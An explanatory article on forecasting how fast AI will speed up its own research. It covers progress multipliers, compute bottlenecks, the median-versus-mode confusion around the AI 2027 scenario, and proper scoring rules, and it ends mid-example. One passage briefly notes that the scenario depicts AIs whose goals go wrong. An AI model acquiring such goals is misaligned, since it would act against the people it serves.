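# Forecasting the Rate of AI Progress Year by Year, and Judging a Forecaster's Record

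## What a forecast of the AI progress rate says

A forecast of the AI progress rate estimates how fast artificial intelligence will improve in each of several coming years. Most AI forecasts instead give a date for one event, such as the year by which AI will write all of a company's software. Forecasters turned to yearly rates because AI already does part of the work of AI research, and if it comes to do most of it, progress could speed up and produce systems that speed it up further. A reader can't tell from a single date whether the forecaster expects this feedback loop.

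Forecasts of the AI progress rate usually use the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves when AI helps with the research than when it doesn't. A multiplier of 1 means no speed-up. The forecast below uses this unit, with invented numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Year | Median progress multiplier | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 2 |
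| 2028 | 3 | 1.5 to 7 |
| 2029 | 5 | 1.6 to 20 |
| 2030 | 10 | 1.7 to 60 |

Each figure is an average over the calendar year, and the forecast holds only if no government imposes a slowdown on AI development.

### Reading the table

Each row summarizes a probability distribution over the values the multiplier might take. The median splits the probability in half, so this forecaster thinks the 2028 multiplier is as likely to be above 3 as below it. An 80% interval leaves out 10% of the probability at each end, so the forecaster gives a 10% chance to values under 1.5 and another 10% to values over 7. The mode is the single most likely value. In a distribution like this one, with a long tail of high values, it lies below the median, perhaps near 2.

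The sentence about governments is the condition. If a government imposes a slowdown in 2028, the forecast lapses from then on, and those years don't count for or against the forecaster. Resolution is deciding what the outcome was. Someone has to do this for each row, preferably under rules everyone knew beforehand, because "the multiplier in 2028" could mean the yearly average or the value in December, at one company or across the industry. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. Over the long run, about 80% of a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome.

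Much of the published work comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its best-known product is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes the automation of AI research step by step. The group now revises its forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

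Real forecasts can be far more lopsided than the invented one. When the AI Futures Project released its new model of AI progress, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), co-author Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on full coding automation by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. His interval starts five years before the median and ends more than fifty years after it. The conditions a forecast assumes matter just as much. For some time the group left it unclear whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and some members' assumptions differed from what the supplementary material implied. In a later 2026 update, the group said that all its forecasts now assume that things go "as fast as is technically feasible".

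Policy researchers read these forecasts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports on a workshop about the automation of AI research. AI companies also use the numbers as thresholds in their own risk assessments.

### What the multiplier compares

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading AI company. In the first, researchers use AI as they normally would, while in the second they may not use any AI from after 2024 to speed up their work. If the second version needs N weeks to make as much software progress as the first makes in one week, the multiplier is N. Neither version may add much computing power ("compute"), and Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest a limit of about 1%. In *AI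 2027*, the fictional company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 than it would without AI assistants. This is a multiplier of 1.5, which means a year's work takes eight months.

Software here covers algorithms and training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a fall in the training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability.

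Two details of the definition affect what the multiplier means. The company without AI may still use models in a "static" role, for instance to generate training data or as the subjects of experiments, but not to plan or code the experiments. The human workforce in the comparison follows past hiring trends, whatever the company's actual headcount. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing researchers it no longer needed, with no change in its AI.

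Since December 2025 the AI Futures Project has called the same quantity "AI software R&D uplift". The older name is clearer, because "uplift" has several other meanings. Nobody can observe the multiplier directly, because it compares a company's progress with what the same company would have achieved without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that there were many credible claims that AI was accelerating algorithmic progress, but that it was hard to tell by how much.

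### Why much faster coding gives a modest multiplier

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programming. Research uplift is the equivalent factor for all the labour of AI research, including reading, planning, discussing results and deciding what to try next. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a productivity claim by the AI company Anthropic, the preferred definition of research uplift is how many times faster every employee would have to work, without AI, for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. Multiplying the number of employees by the same factor would be worth much less than this speedup. The share of code that AI writes is hard to convert into either kind of uplift.

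Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked through the conversion from code to research using a figure from Anthropic. Between April and June 2026, the amount of code each contributor merged daily was eight times its 2021–2024 level. Suppose that researchers spend half their time coding, before and after, and that AI helps with nothing else. Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard economic formula in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to one:

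research uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Research requires compute for experiments as well as labour, and AI assistance does not supply more compute. Kwa uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, taken from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. With these, the eightfold rise in code speeds up research as a whole by a factor of only 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

Kwa's starting figure may be too high, since AI can pad out code or produce code that hardly anyone needs. He also notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusions. The exponents are guesses too. Redwood Research calls a labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which for a fourfold research uplift gives a multiplier between 1.5 and 2.6.

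The same effect appears at the extreme. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* is an AI that does the best human coder's work in AI research, much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it makes coding about 100 times faster, and still forecast a multiplier of only 5. Writing code then takes almost no time, but the company still has to wait for experiments, interpret them and choose the next ones. The gains come from getting more out of the same chips. The company can put all its compute into the most valuable project for a while, because that team no longer leaves the chips idle while it codes (a factor of 1.5 to 3). It can also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2), and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). But copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which may reduce the gain (0.8 to 1). The guesses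 multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, and Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5.

The group's newer model includes this limit explicitly. Lifland recalled in Daniel Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that even unlimited coding labour yields a multiplier of only about 15 in that model, because the company's compute is still fixed and its judgement about which experiments to run is no better.

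Researchers disagree about how much limited compute would constrain AI progress. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster. The report concluded that even with 900 times the cognitive labour, compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another; 0 means not at all, and the Cobb-Douglas formula assumes 1. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software development generally, and find that large gains in writing code have only partly reached released software. Their estimate does not cover substitution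 between labour and compute, which is the subject of the dispute about AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour and compute are easier to substitute than economic estimates from other fields suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that an AI with better judgement could pick more valuable experiments, which would speed up progress even if each experiment took as long as before. A forecaster who expects AI to acquire that judgement soon can reasonably forecast much larger multipliers than one who expects it only to code.

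### From software to all progress

AI also improves because companies train it on more and better chips, and a multiplier on software leaves that part alone. Forecasters often combine the two in a measure called effective compute: the physical compute used in training, times the efficiency of the software. Growth in a product adds up when one counts in powers of ten. If a share *s* of ordinary progress comes from software and the multiplier is *m*, the whole moves at

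total speed-up = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*)

If the software share *s* is one half, the invented forecast's multiplier of 3 for 2028 gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so tripling software progress doubles total progress. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* likewise attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to algorithmic progress, so ten times the algorithmic progress means about five times the overall improvement. Redwood Research puts the software share nearer two thirds, which raises the overall multiplier for 2028 from 2 to about 2.3.

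Confusing these layers matters in practice because Anthropic treats a doubling of its overall pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. Kwa applies the doubling to research output and finds that it requires a research uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research also counts growth in training compute as part of overall progress. Its calculation assumes that AI does not speed up this growth, so the required uplift is about 5.3. Anthropic estimated that the doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. Its staff survey had put the observed uplift at 4, so the requirement would be around 40 if the survey measured the same thing. Redwood Research doubts that a 40-fold uplift would only double the pace of progress.

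### Growth rates and the pace ratio

A multiplier of 2 compares two companies facing the same problems at the same moment. It does not mean that AI capability grows twice as fast as it did last year, because research gets harder from one year to the next as the easier discoveries run out.

An example shows the difference between the multiplier and the growth rate. Suppose a company has accumulated 4 units of research, adds 1 unit a year without AI, and has software whose efficiency is proportional to the total. Without AI, the total grows from 4 to 5 in the first year, or 25%. If the multiplier is instead always 2, the total grows from 4 to 6 in the first year (50%), from 6 to 8 in the second (33%) and from 8 to 10 in the third (25%). Growth has fallen back to 25% by the third year, but the multiplier is still 2, because without AI the company would have gone only from 8 to 9 that year.

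The original timelines model for *AI 2027* contained this error. It assumed that a twofold speed-up would double the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as the speed-up lasted. The AI Futures Project's revised model corrected the error and assumed smaller speed-ups from early systems. Together, these changes moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later.

The pace ratio divides the measured change in some quantity by the change a published scenario predicted for the same period, so 0.65 means 65% of the scenario's speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that actual progress is roughly 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. A ratio of 0.75 is compatible with a multiplier of 1.5, because AI can speed up research by half while progress remains slower than in the scenario.

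### Adding up the years

One calendar year at a multiplier of 1.5 brings as much software progress as 1.5 years unaided by AI. The medians in the invented table therefore add up to 1.5 + 3 + 5 + 10 = 19.5 years of unaided progress in four calendar years. The last year supplies 10 of them, more than the other three combined. If software is half of all progress and compute grows as usual, the four years amount to 11.75 years at the ordinary overall pace. These totals assume that the multiplier equals its median every year. Unaided years also measure the amount of research done, and 19 years of research bring less than 19 times the gains of the first year.

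Forecasters also use the rate of progress to estimate when AI will reach a given milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that humans alone would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers, unless the first superhuman coder already matched them. At a constant multiplier of 5, that work would take a little under ten months. Their simulation, which lets the multiplier rise along the way and includes a 15% chance that there is no gap, gives a median of about 0.3 years.

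The late years also account for most of the possible error in the total. Doubling the 2027 entry in the table adds a year and a half to the total, while doubling the 2030 entry adds ten years. The row that resolves first has the least effect. The 2030 row also has by far the widest interval, from 1.7 to 60.

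## Median, mode and most likely path

Forecasters often publish just one number from a whole distribution. A distribution's median, mode and mean can be years apart, so a reader who mistakes one for another will misjudge both the forecast and any later change to it. This happened with *AI 2027* in January 2026, when newspapers reported that its lead author had pushed his forecast back by several years. They reported this partly because they had compared an old mode with newer figures of a different kind.

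### One forecast, several summaries

The table below is an invented forecast of the year in which AI automates all coding at a leading company.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 24% | 24% |
| 2028 | 20% | 44% |
| 2029 | 13% | 57% |
| 2030 | 9% | 66% |
| 2031 | 6% | 72% |
| Later or never | 28% | |

The mode is 2027, the year with the highest chance of arrival. The median is 2029, the year in which the cumulative chance of arrival passes 50%. The forecaster can state both without contradiction, and also believes there is a 76% chance that arrival will come after 2027.

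The mode depends on how one divides time. "Later or never" is more likely than any single year, so a forecaster who had to pick one row of the table would pick it. The median stays in 2029 however one groups the later years.

This forecast has no mean, because "never" has no date. If AI did arrive in all the late cases, with dates spread evenly from 2032 to 2048 (averaging 2040), the mean would fall between 2031 and 2032. If those dates averaged 2060, the mean would be 2037. The mean therefore depends heavily on the part of the forecast the forecaster knows least about, which is a good reason to report medians for arrival dates.

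Progress multipliers raise the same problem in a milder form. Suppose that the part of the multiplier above 1 has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let its median be 1 and the spread of the logarithm (its standard deviation, sigma) be 0.8. Then

mode = 1 + e^(−0.8²) ≈ 1.53

median = 1 + 1 = 2

mean = 1 + e^(0.8²/2) ≈ 2.38

Two forecasters with exactly these beliefs could therefore appear to disagree if one said that AI makes software progress about 50% faster and the other said that it more than doubles the speed.

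Forecasters often plot multipliers on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 10 to 20. If they calculate each summary on that scale and convert it back to a multiplier, two of the three change.

| Summary | Found on an ordinary scale | Found on a log scale and converted back |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.53 | 1.68 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.38 | 2.15 |

Changing the scale doesn't change which outcome is the median, because half of the probability still lies on each side of it. The mode can change, because it is the point where probability is densest per unit of the scale, and a new scale can stretch some parts and squeeze others. The mean can also change, because it depends on the distances between outcomes.

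As with a log scale, the median converts directly from multipliers to times, but the mean does not. At a multiplier of *m*, a year's work takes 12/*m* months. The median multiplier of 2 converts to six months, which is the median time. The mean multiplier of 2.38 converts to about five months, but the mean time under this forecast is six.

### Which errors each summary minimises

The best single number to give depends on how errors are scored, as Gneiting (2009) sets out in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. If the penalty is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, the forecaster should give the median. If the penalty is the square of that distance, which penalizes large misses much more, the forecaster should give the mean. If all that counts is whether the outcome falls within a stated margin of the forecast, the forecaster should give the number with the most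 probability within that margin on either side.

| Penalty | Best answer | Arrival example (late arrivals evenly across 2032–2048) | Multiplier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | Mode, or middle of the likeliest interval | 2027 | 1.53 for a tiny margin, 1.73 for a margin of 0.5 |
| Absolute error | Median | 2029 | 2 |
| Squared error | Mean | 2031.6 | 2.38 |

In the arrival example, a forecaster who names 2027 has a 24% chance of being right, compared with 13% for one who names 2029. But a forecast of 2027 is off by 4.6 years on average, and a forecast of 2029 by 4.0.

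No score rewards a forecaster for reporting the exact mode of a continuous quantity such as a multiplier. Gneiting had left this question open, and Heinrich settled it in 2014, as Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) report in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*. Heinrich's proof uses distributions with a tall, thin peak that holds almost no probability, so outcomes hardly ever land there. Dearborn and Frongillo then tried scoring a few other quantities and calculating the mode from them, but showed that this also fails for a broad class of quantities.

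The mode is easier to score when the forecast is a whole number. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) notes that hit-or-miss scoring rewards the mode of a count, and that essentially no other score does. A grader can therefore test a modal year, but only by checking whether the event happened in that year, so a forecast that is one year late scores as badly as one that is thirty years late.

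Scoring forecasts with the wrong penalty for errors can rank a poor forecaster above a good one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew how the price was generated gave the true mean each day, a pessimist always answered 0.05, and an optimist always answered 5. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist won when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. He also added a forecaster who knew the penalty in advance and chose the best answer for it, and whose absolute error was 0.86.

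Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should either announce beforehand how errors will be penalized or say which summary they want, such as the median. If a forecaster writes only "my prediction is 2027", readers know neither, so they can't tell whether an arrival in 2029 would be a two-year miss or roughly what the forecaster had in mind. Scoring the forecaster's whole probability distribution avoids having to choose a single-number summary.

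### Yearly medians are not a history

A table of yearly medians may not be a forecast of how the multiplier will grow, even though it looks like one. For example, a forecaster might see two ways the next three years could go.

| Path | Probability | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 1.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Slow | 60% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The yearly medians are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7, the same as the slow path. They don't reflect the 40% chance that the multiplier reaches 20 in the third year. If the forecaster raised the probability of the fast path to 51%, the third-year median would jump from 1.7 to 20. The yearly means would be 1.3, 2.4 and 9.0, a path the forecaster considers impossible.

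With only two paths, the medians always follow the likelier one. Adding a third path can make the sequence of medians impossible as well. If half of the slow cases instead begin with a burst that fades, 30% of the probability stays on the slow path and 30% moves to a path with multipliers of 1.8, 2 and 1.5. The yearly medians are then 1.5, 2 and 1.7. These come from the fast path, the fading burst and the slow path respectively, and no single path contains all three. A reader would also conclude that the forecaster expects the multiplier to fall in the third year, although it has a 70% chance of rising.

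The modal path is the single most likely course of events over the whole period. In the example with two paths, it is the slow one. Once the slow cases are divided, it is the fast one, which has a 40% chance against 30% for each slow path, although the slow paths still have a combined chance of 60%. Similarly, in a real forecast, fast progress may only require current trends to continue, while slow progress could come from a shortage of chips, a technical obstacle, a war or a regulation. Each of these may be unlikely, but it can still be more likely than not that at least one of them causes a delay. The modal path then reaches a milestone before the median date.

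### What a detailed scenario represents

A month-by-month scenario has to follow one consistent course of events, so it is more like a modal path than a row of medians. Lifland described *AI 2027* to Filan as an attempt to be as plausible as possible at a high level of detail. The authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the largest points, such as the date, government involvement and whether the AI's goals go wrong, but they considered many of the details improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs develop in the story.

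He also explained why they did not choose the likeliest event at each step. Suppose that every month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. A writer who always picks the likelier option will leave out all such events. The chance of no such event in three years is 0.97^36, or about 33%, so about two times in three the world would have at least one extraordinary event that the story lacks. The most likely number of these events over three years is one (37%), but the most likely month-by-month record still contains none, because an event is unlikely in any particular month. Lifland thought that the group had probably included too few strange events, though he added that each one gives critics something to criticize.

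### Runs at median settings

Readers can also mistake the result of a single model run for a median forecast. A model of AI progress has inputs, or parameters, such as the growth rate of compute, and the forecaster is uncertain about each. To get a median date, the forecaster can run the model many times with inputs drawn at random (a Monte Carlo simulation) and take the date by which half the runs reach the milestone. Setting every input to its own median and running the model once is quicker, but the result sometimes differs a good deal from the median date, so the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists it separately.

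Running a model once with every input at its median may not give the median outcome. Suppose a project has two consecutive stages, each of which takes one, two or six years with equal probability, independently of the other. The median for each stage is two years, so a single run at median settings gives four. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is seven. The median is this high because a single six-year stage brings the total to at least seven years, and the chance that at least one stage takes six years is 5/9.

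The same effect makes it risky to subtract one median from another. In the interview with Filan, Lifland's median was about 2032 for the Automated Coder and about 2035 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI that beats top human experts at practically all cognitive tasks. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two events was only about 1.25 years.

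Forecasters may also disagree with their own model. The AI Futures Project separates model outputs from "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which an author adjusts for factors missing from the model. In January 2026, Lifland's own median was about a year and a half later than his model's output for the Automated Coder and about a year and a half earlier for AGI. He thought the model predicted too slow a progression between the two milestones because it left out AI's effect on hardware research and on the wider economy.

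### Why AI 2027 was set in 2027

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began drafting the scenario in early 2024, and as lead author he set the date. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. He said the main reason was a forecasting argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed for the project, although he suspected that slowing gains from larger training runs had already shaped his intuitions.

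At publication, the two versions of the group's timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, because he allowed for the chance that the model was flawed or incomplete. He added a year to get his AGI median of 2031.

The team kept the story in 2027 anyway. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, and that "it would be annoying to change". Lifland told Filan that moving the events by a year or two would have taken a great deal of work, and that practically everyone on the team saw 2027 as close to the most likely year. A footnote on the scenario's front page, quoted in *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*, described the story as "something like our mode" and the group's median as "somewhat longer", but gave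 no dates for the medians.

Alexander also suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one in five chance that events go at least that fast. The mode can still be 2027. In the invented arrival forecast, 2027 is the most likely year, even though the chance of arrival by the end of it is only 24%.

### The press reports of January 2026

In January, soon after the release of the *AI Futures Model*, The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. Other news outlets repeated the story. The Irish Examiner wrote in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a longer Romanian account of the Guardian article, compared the old date for fully autonomous coding, 2027, with a new one in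 the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* made the same comparison.

The Guardian story included the necessary caution, but its central comparison did not reflect it. According to Antena 3, the story described 2027 as the team's "most likely" guess and mentioned that some members expected later dates. It also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

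In its clarification, the AI Futures Project traced the confusion to several sources. The Guardian, The Independent and other papers had compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings. Journalists also mistook that output for Kokotajlo's view, although the model's website used Lifland's parameters by default, with a note saying so. Some articles also implied that the authors had been confident of a 2027 arrival. The group accepted part of the blame for the comparison because it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

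The clarification includes a table meant to prevent this error. For each milestone, the table distinguishes the modal year, the median arrival date and the arrival date at median settings. For each of these measures, it also distinguishes the authors' all-things-considered forecasts from the outputs of the old and new models. A fair comparison of forecasts made on two dates uses the same milestone, measure and source for both. The clarification also lists the authors' past medians for AGI, which the following comparison uses.

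| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both medians had moved later since publication, so the newspapers were right about the direction of the change, but they exaggerated its size. If "2028" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years. A reader who compared the scenario's superintelligence in 2027 with the reported 2034 would have seen a delay of seven years. Modes moved less than medians. In the interview with Filan, Lifland put the modal year for both of them at around 2028 or 2029.

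The older entries in the group's list are less exact than they look, because Lifland compiled it partly from remarks about related events. Kokotajlo's entry for April 2025, for example, comes from Alexander's sentence about an "intelligence explosion", the rapid self-improvement of AI, which need not coincide with AGI. The medians also changed after January. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his Automated Coder date earlier again, according to the AI Futures Project's quarterly update.

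### The dispute over the title

Critics argue that no footnote could correct the impression given by the name *AI 2027*. Most people who hear of the scenario know only its title and perhaps its ending, and they will take 2027 for its central estimate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander all had later medians, so on this view they were advertising a date they themselves thought too early. Critics also worry that if 2027 passes without the events in the story, the public may dismiss its authors and anyone else who warns about advanced AI. Some would have preferred a story set in 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's.

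The authors reply that they stated their uncertainty and never claimed that AGI would arrive in 2027. One of them thinks a scenario can fairly use the modal year if that year is not at the extremes of the distribution and readers know it is the mode. Supporters add that a dangerous event deserves a warning even when its probability is well below 50%. Kokotajlo has said that, with hindsight, "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title. Lifland told Filan that the title had helped focus attention on the date more than the group had anticipated, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median. He still thought that many people had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could arrive soon.

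The choice of year is easier to defend than the title. A writer who must choose one year and believes the invented arrival forecast has a 24% chance of being right with 2027 and only 13% with 2029. But the title leaves out the 76% chance that the year is wrong. A long tail of late dates also makes the median later than the mode, so events will usually lag behind a story set in the modal year, even if the forecast behind it is sound.

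The word "expects" can cause the same confusion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a November 2026 conversation in which Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that AIs would surpass every human expert before 2029. Later in the introduction, Patel writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence "next year", in 2027. The first forecast puts Kokotajlo's median for AIs surpassing every human expert before 2029, but not specifically in 2027, and the introduction doesn't show whether "expects" refers to a median or a mode.

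## Scoring rules for yearly forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, so that a grader can add up a forecaster's results over several years or compare two forecasters. If the forecaster published a whole distribution, the rule can use all of it. Different rules penalize different faults, so the choice of rule can determine which of two forecasters scores better.

### Yes-or-no questions

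Some forecasts give the probability of a single event, such as the 44% chance in the invented arrival forecast that AI automates all coding at a leading company by the end of 2028. The usual rule here is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 44% forecast scores 0.31 if the event happens by then and 0.19 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score.

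A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating *q*. A scoring rule is proper if no other answer has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one. The absolute difference between *p* and *o* is not a proper score, because someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

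### The log score

For a continuous quantity such as the multiplier, a forecast has a density, which measures how thickly the probability lies at each value. The log score is the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome *x*:

log score = ln *f*(*x*)

A higher log score is better. On a yes-or-no question, *f*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. The score does not depend on the rest of the distribution, and a forecaster who gave the actual outcome zero probability scores minus infinity.

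Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, link the log score to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The proof that the log score is proper takes a few lines. Suppose the forecaster believes the density *q* but reports *p*. The expected loss from misreporting is

∫ *q* ln *q* − ∫ *q* ln *p* = −∫ *q* ln(*p*/*q*)

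Because ln *t* is never greater than *t* − 1, this is at least

−∫ *q* (*p*/*q* − 1) = −(∫ *p* − ∫ *q*) = −(1 − 1) = 0

The two sides are equal only if *p* and *q* are the same, so misreporting always costs something.

The proof fails if a rule scores the density itself instead of its logarithm. Gneiting and Raftery demonstrated the problem with 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread among the runs, so the forecasts needed widening. They multiplied the spread by various factors to find which gave the best score under each rule. The best factor was 2.41 under the log score but 0.05 under the bare density, which put nearly all the probability close to a single value that was often wrong.

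### CRPS and quantile loss

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also uses the whole distribution, but it gives credit for near misses. It has two equivalent forms:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*y*) − **1**{*y* ≥ *x*})² d*y* = E|*X* − *x*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

*F*(*y*) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most *y*, and **1**{*y* ≥ *x*} is 1 when *y* is at or above the outcome *x* and 0 otherwise. The first form adds up Brier scores for every threshold, such as whether the multiplier will be at most 1.5 or at most 1.6. In the second form, *X* and *X*′ are independent random draws from the forecast, and the score is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. Lower scores are better, and for a single-point forecast the CRPS is the absolute error.

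Gneiting and Raftery think credit for near misses is especially desirable when forecasts have more than one peak. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, draws the opposite conclusion. A forecast gets its best possible CRPS when the outcome lands on its median, however little probability the forecaster put there. Du compares two forecasts with the same two-peaked shape but different centres. When the outcome falls between one forecast's peaks, where that forecast put no probability, that forecast still gets a better CRPS than the other, which has a peak there. Someone who expects AI progress either to speed up explosively or to stall would therefore get their best CRPS from an outcome in between, which they may consider unlikely.

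Many forecasters publish only a median and an interval. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores each published number separately. If the forecaster says there is a probability α that the value will be below *r*, the loss is

α(*x* − *r*) if the outcome *x* is above *r*

(1 − α)(*r* − *x*) if it is below

For a median, this is half the absolute error. For the upper end of an 80% interval, where α is 0.9, each unit of overshoot by the outcome costs nine times as much as a unit on the other side. Adding the losses at the two ends of the interval and multiplying by ten gives what Gneiting and Raftery call the interval score, which for an 80% interval is

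interval score = width + 10 × distance by which the outcome missed the interval

A forecaster can't improve the interval score just by widening the interval. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains that the weighted interval score, an average of interval scores, approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as the number of evenly spaced intervals increases.

### Choosing the scale

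Multipliers should be scored on the logarithm of their excess, which is the multiplier minus 1. The excess is the part of the speed that comes from AI, and forecasters expect it to grow roughly exponentially, at least for a while. The AI Futures Project tracks the doubling time of the excess for coding uplift, and Kokotajlo's median for it in August 2026 was five months.

When a quantity doubles every year, a forecast that is double the true value is one year early, whether it is too high by 0.2 or by 9. On a natural log scale, both errors are 0.69. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) similarly point out that, for epidemics, the error on the log scale is the error in the average growth rate times the length of the forecast.

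On the raw scale, errors in the later years dominate the total. The invented forecast for 2027 to 2030 had median excesses of 0.5, 2, 4 and 9. If each excess turns out to be twice its median, the raw errors are also 0.5, 2, 4 and 9, and 2030 alone accounts for 58% of the total. Raw errors are also smaller for forecasts that are too low than for forecasts that are too high by the same factor. If the true excess is 0.8, forecasts of 0.4 and 1.6 are both wrong by a factor of two, but their raw errors are 0.4 and 0.8.

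Taking the logarithm of the multiplier without subtracting 1 solves only part of the problem. Multipliers of 1.1 and 1.2 are then only 0.09 apart, although AI contributes twice as much in the second case. A bell curve on that scale also gives some probability to multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI slows research down.

The log of the excess puts multipliers of 1.01 and 1.02 far apart, although nobody can measure the multiplier that precisely, and it is undefined when the multiplier is exactly 1. Bosse and colleagues suggest adding a small constant before taking logarithms. The constant has little effect once the excess is more than five times the constant, and almost none beyond fifty times. The grader should fix the constant in advance and transform both forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS after scoring makes the score improper, and in a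 simulation by Bosse and colleagues it favoured overconfident forecasts.

The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the same on every scale, because changing the scale multiplies both of their densities at the outcome by the same factor. The scale still matters if a forecaster gave only a median and an interval. The grader then has to choose a density that fits them, and a bell curve on the raw scale is a different forecast from a bell curve on the log scale.

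### Two forecasters over four years

Suppose the excess is 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.8 in four successive years. Forecaster A expected it to double every year, and forecaster B expected it to grow by about half. Both used a bell curve on the log scale, A with a sigma of 0.4 and B with a sigma of 0.8. A's 80% interval runs from the median divided by 1.67 to the median times 1.67, and B's runs from the median divided by 2.79 to the median times 2.79.

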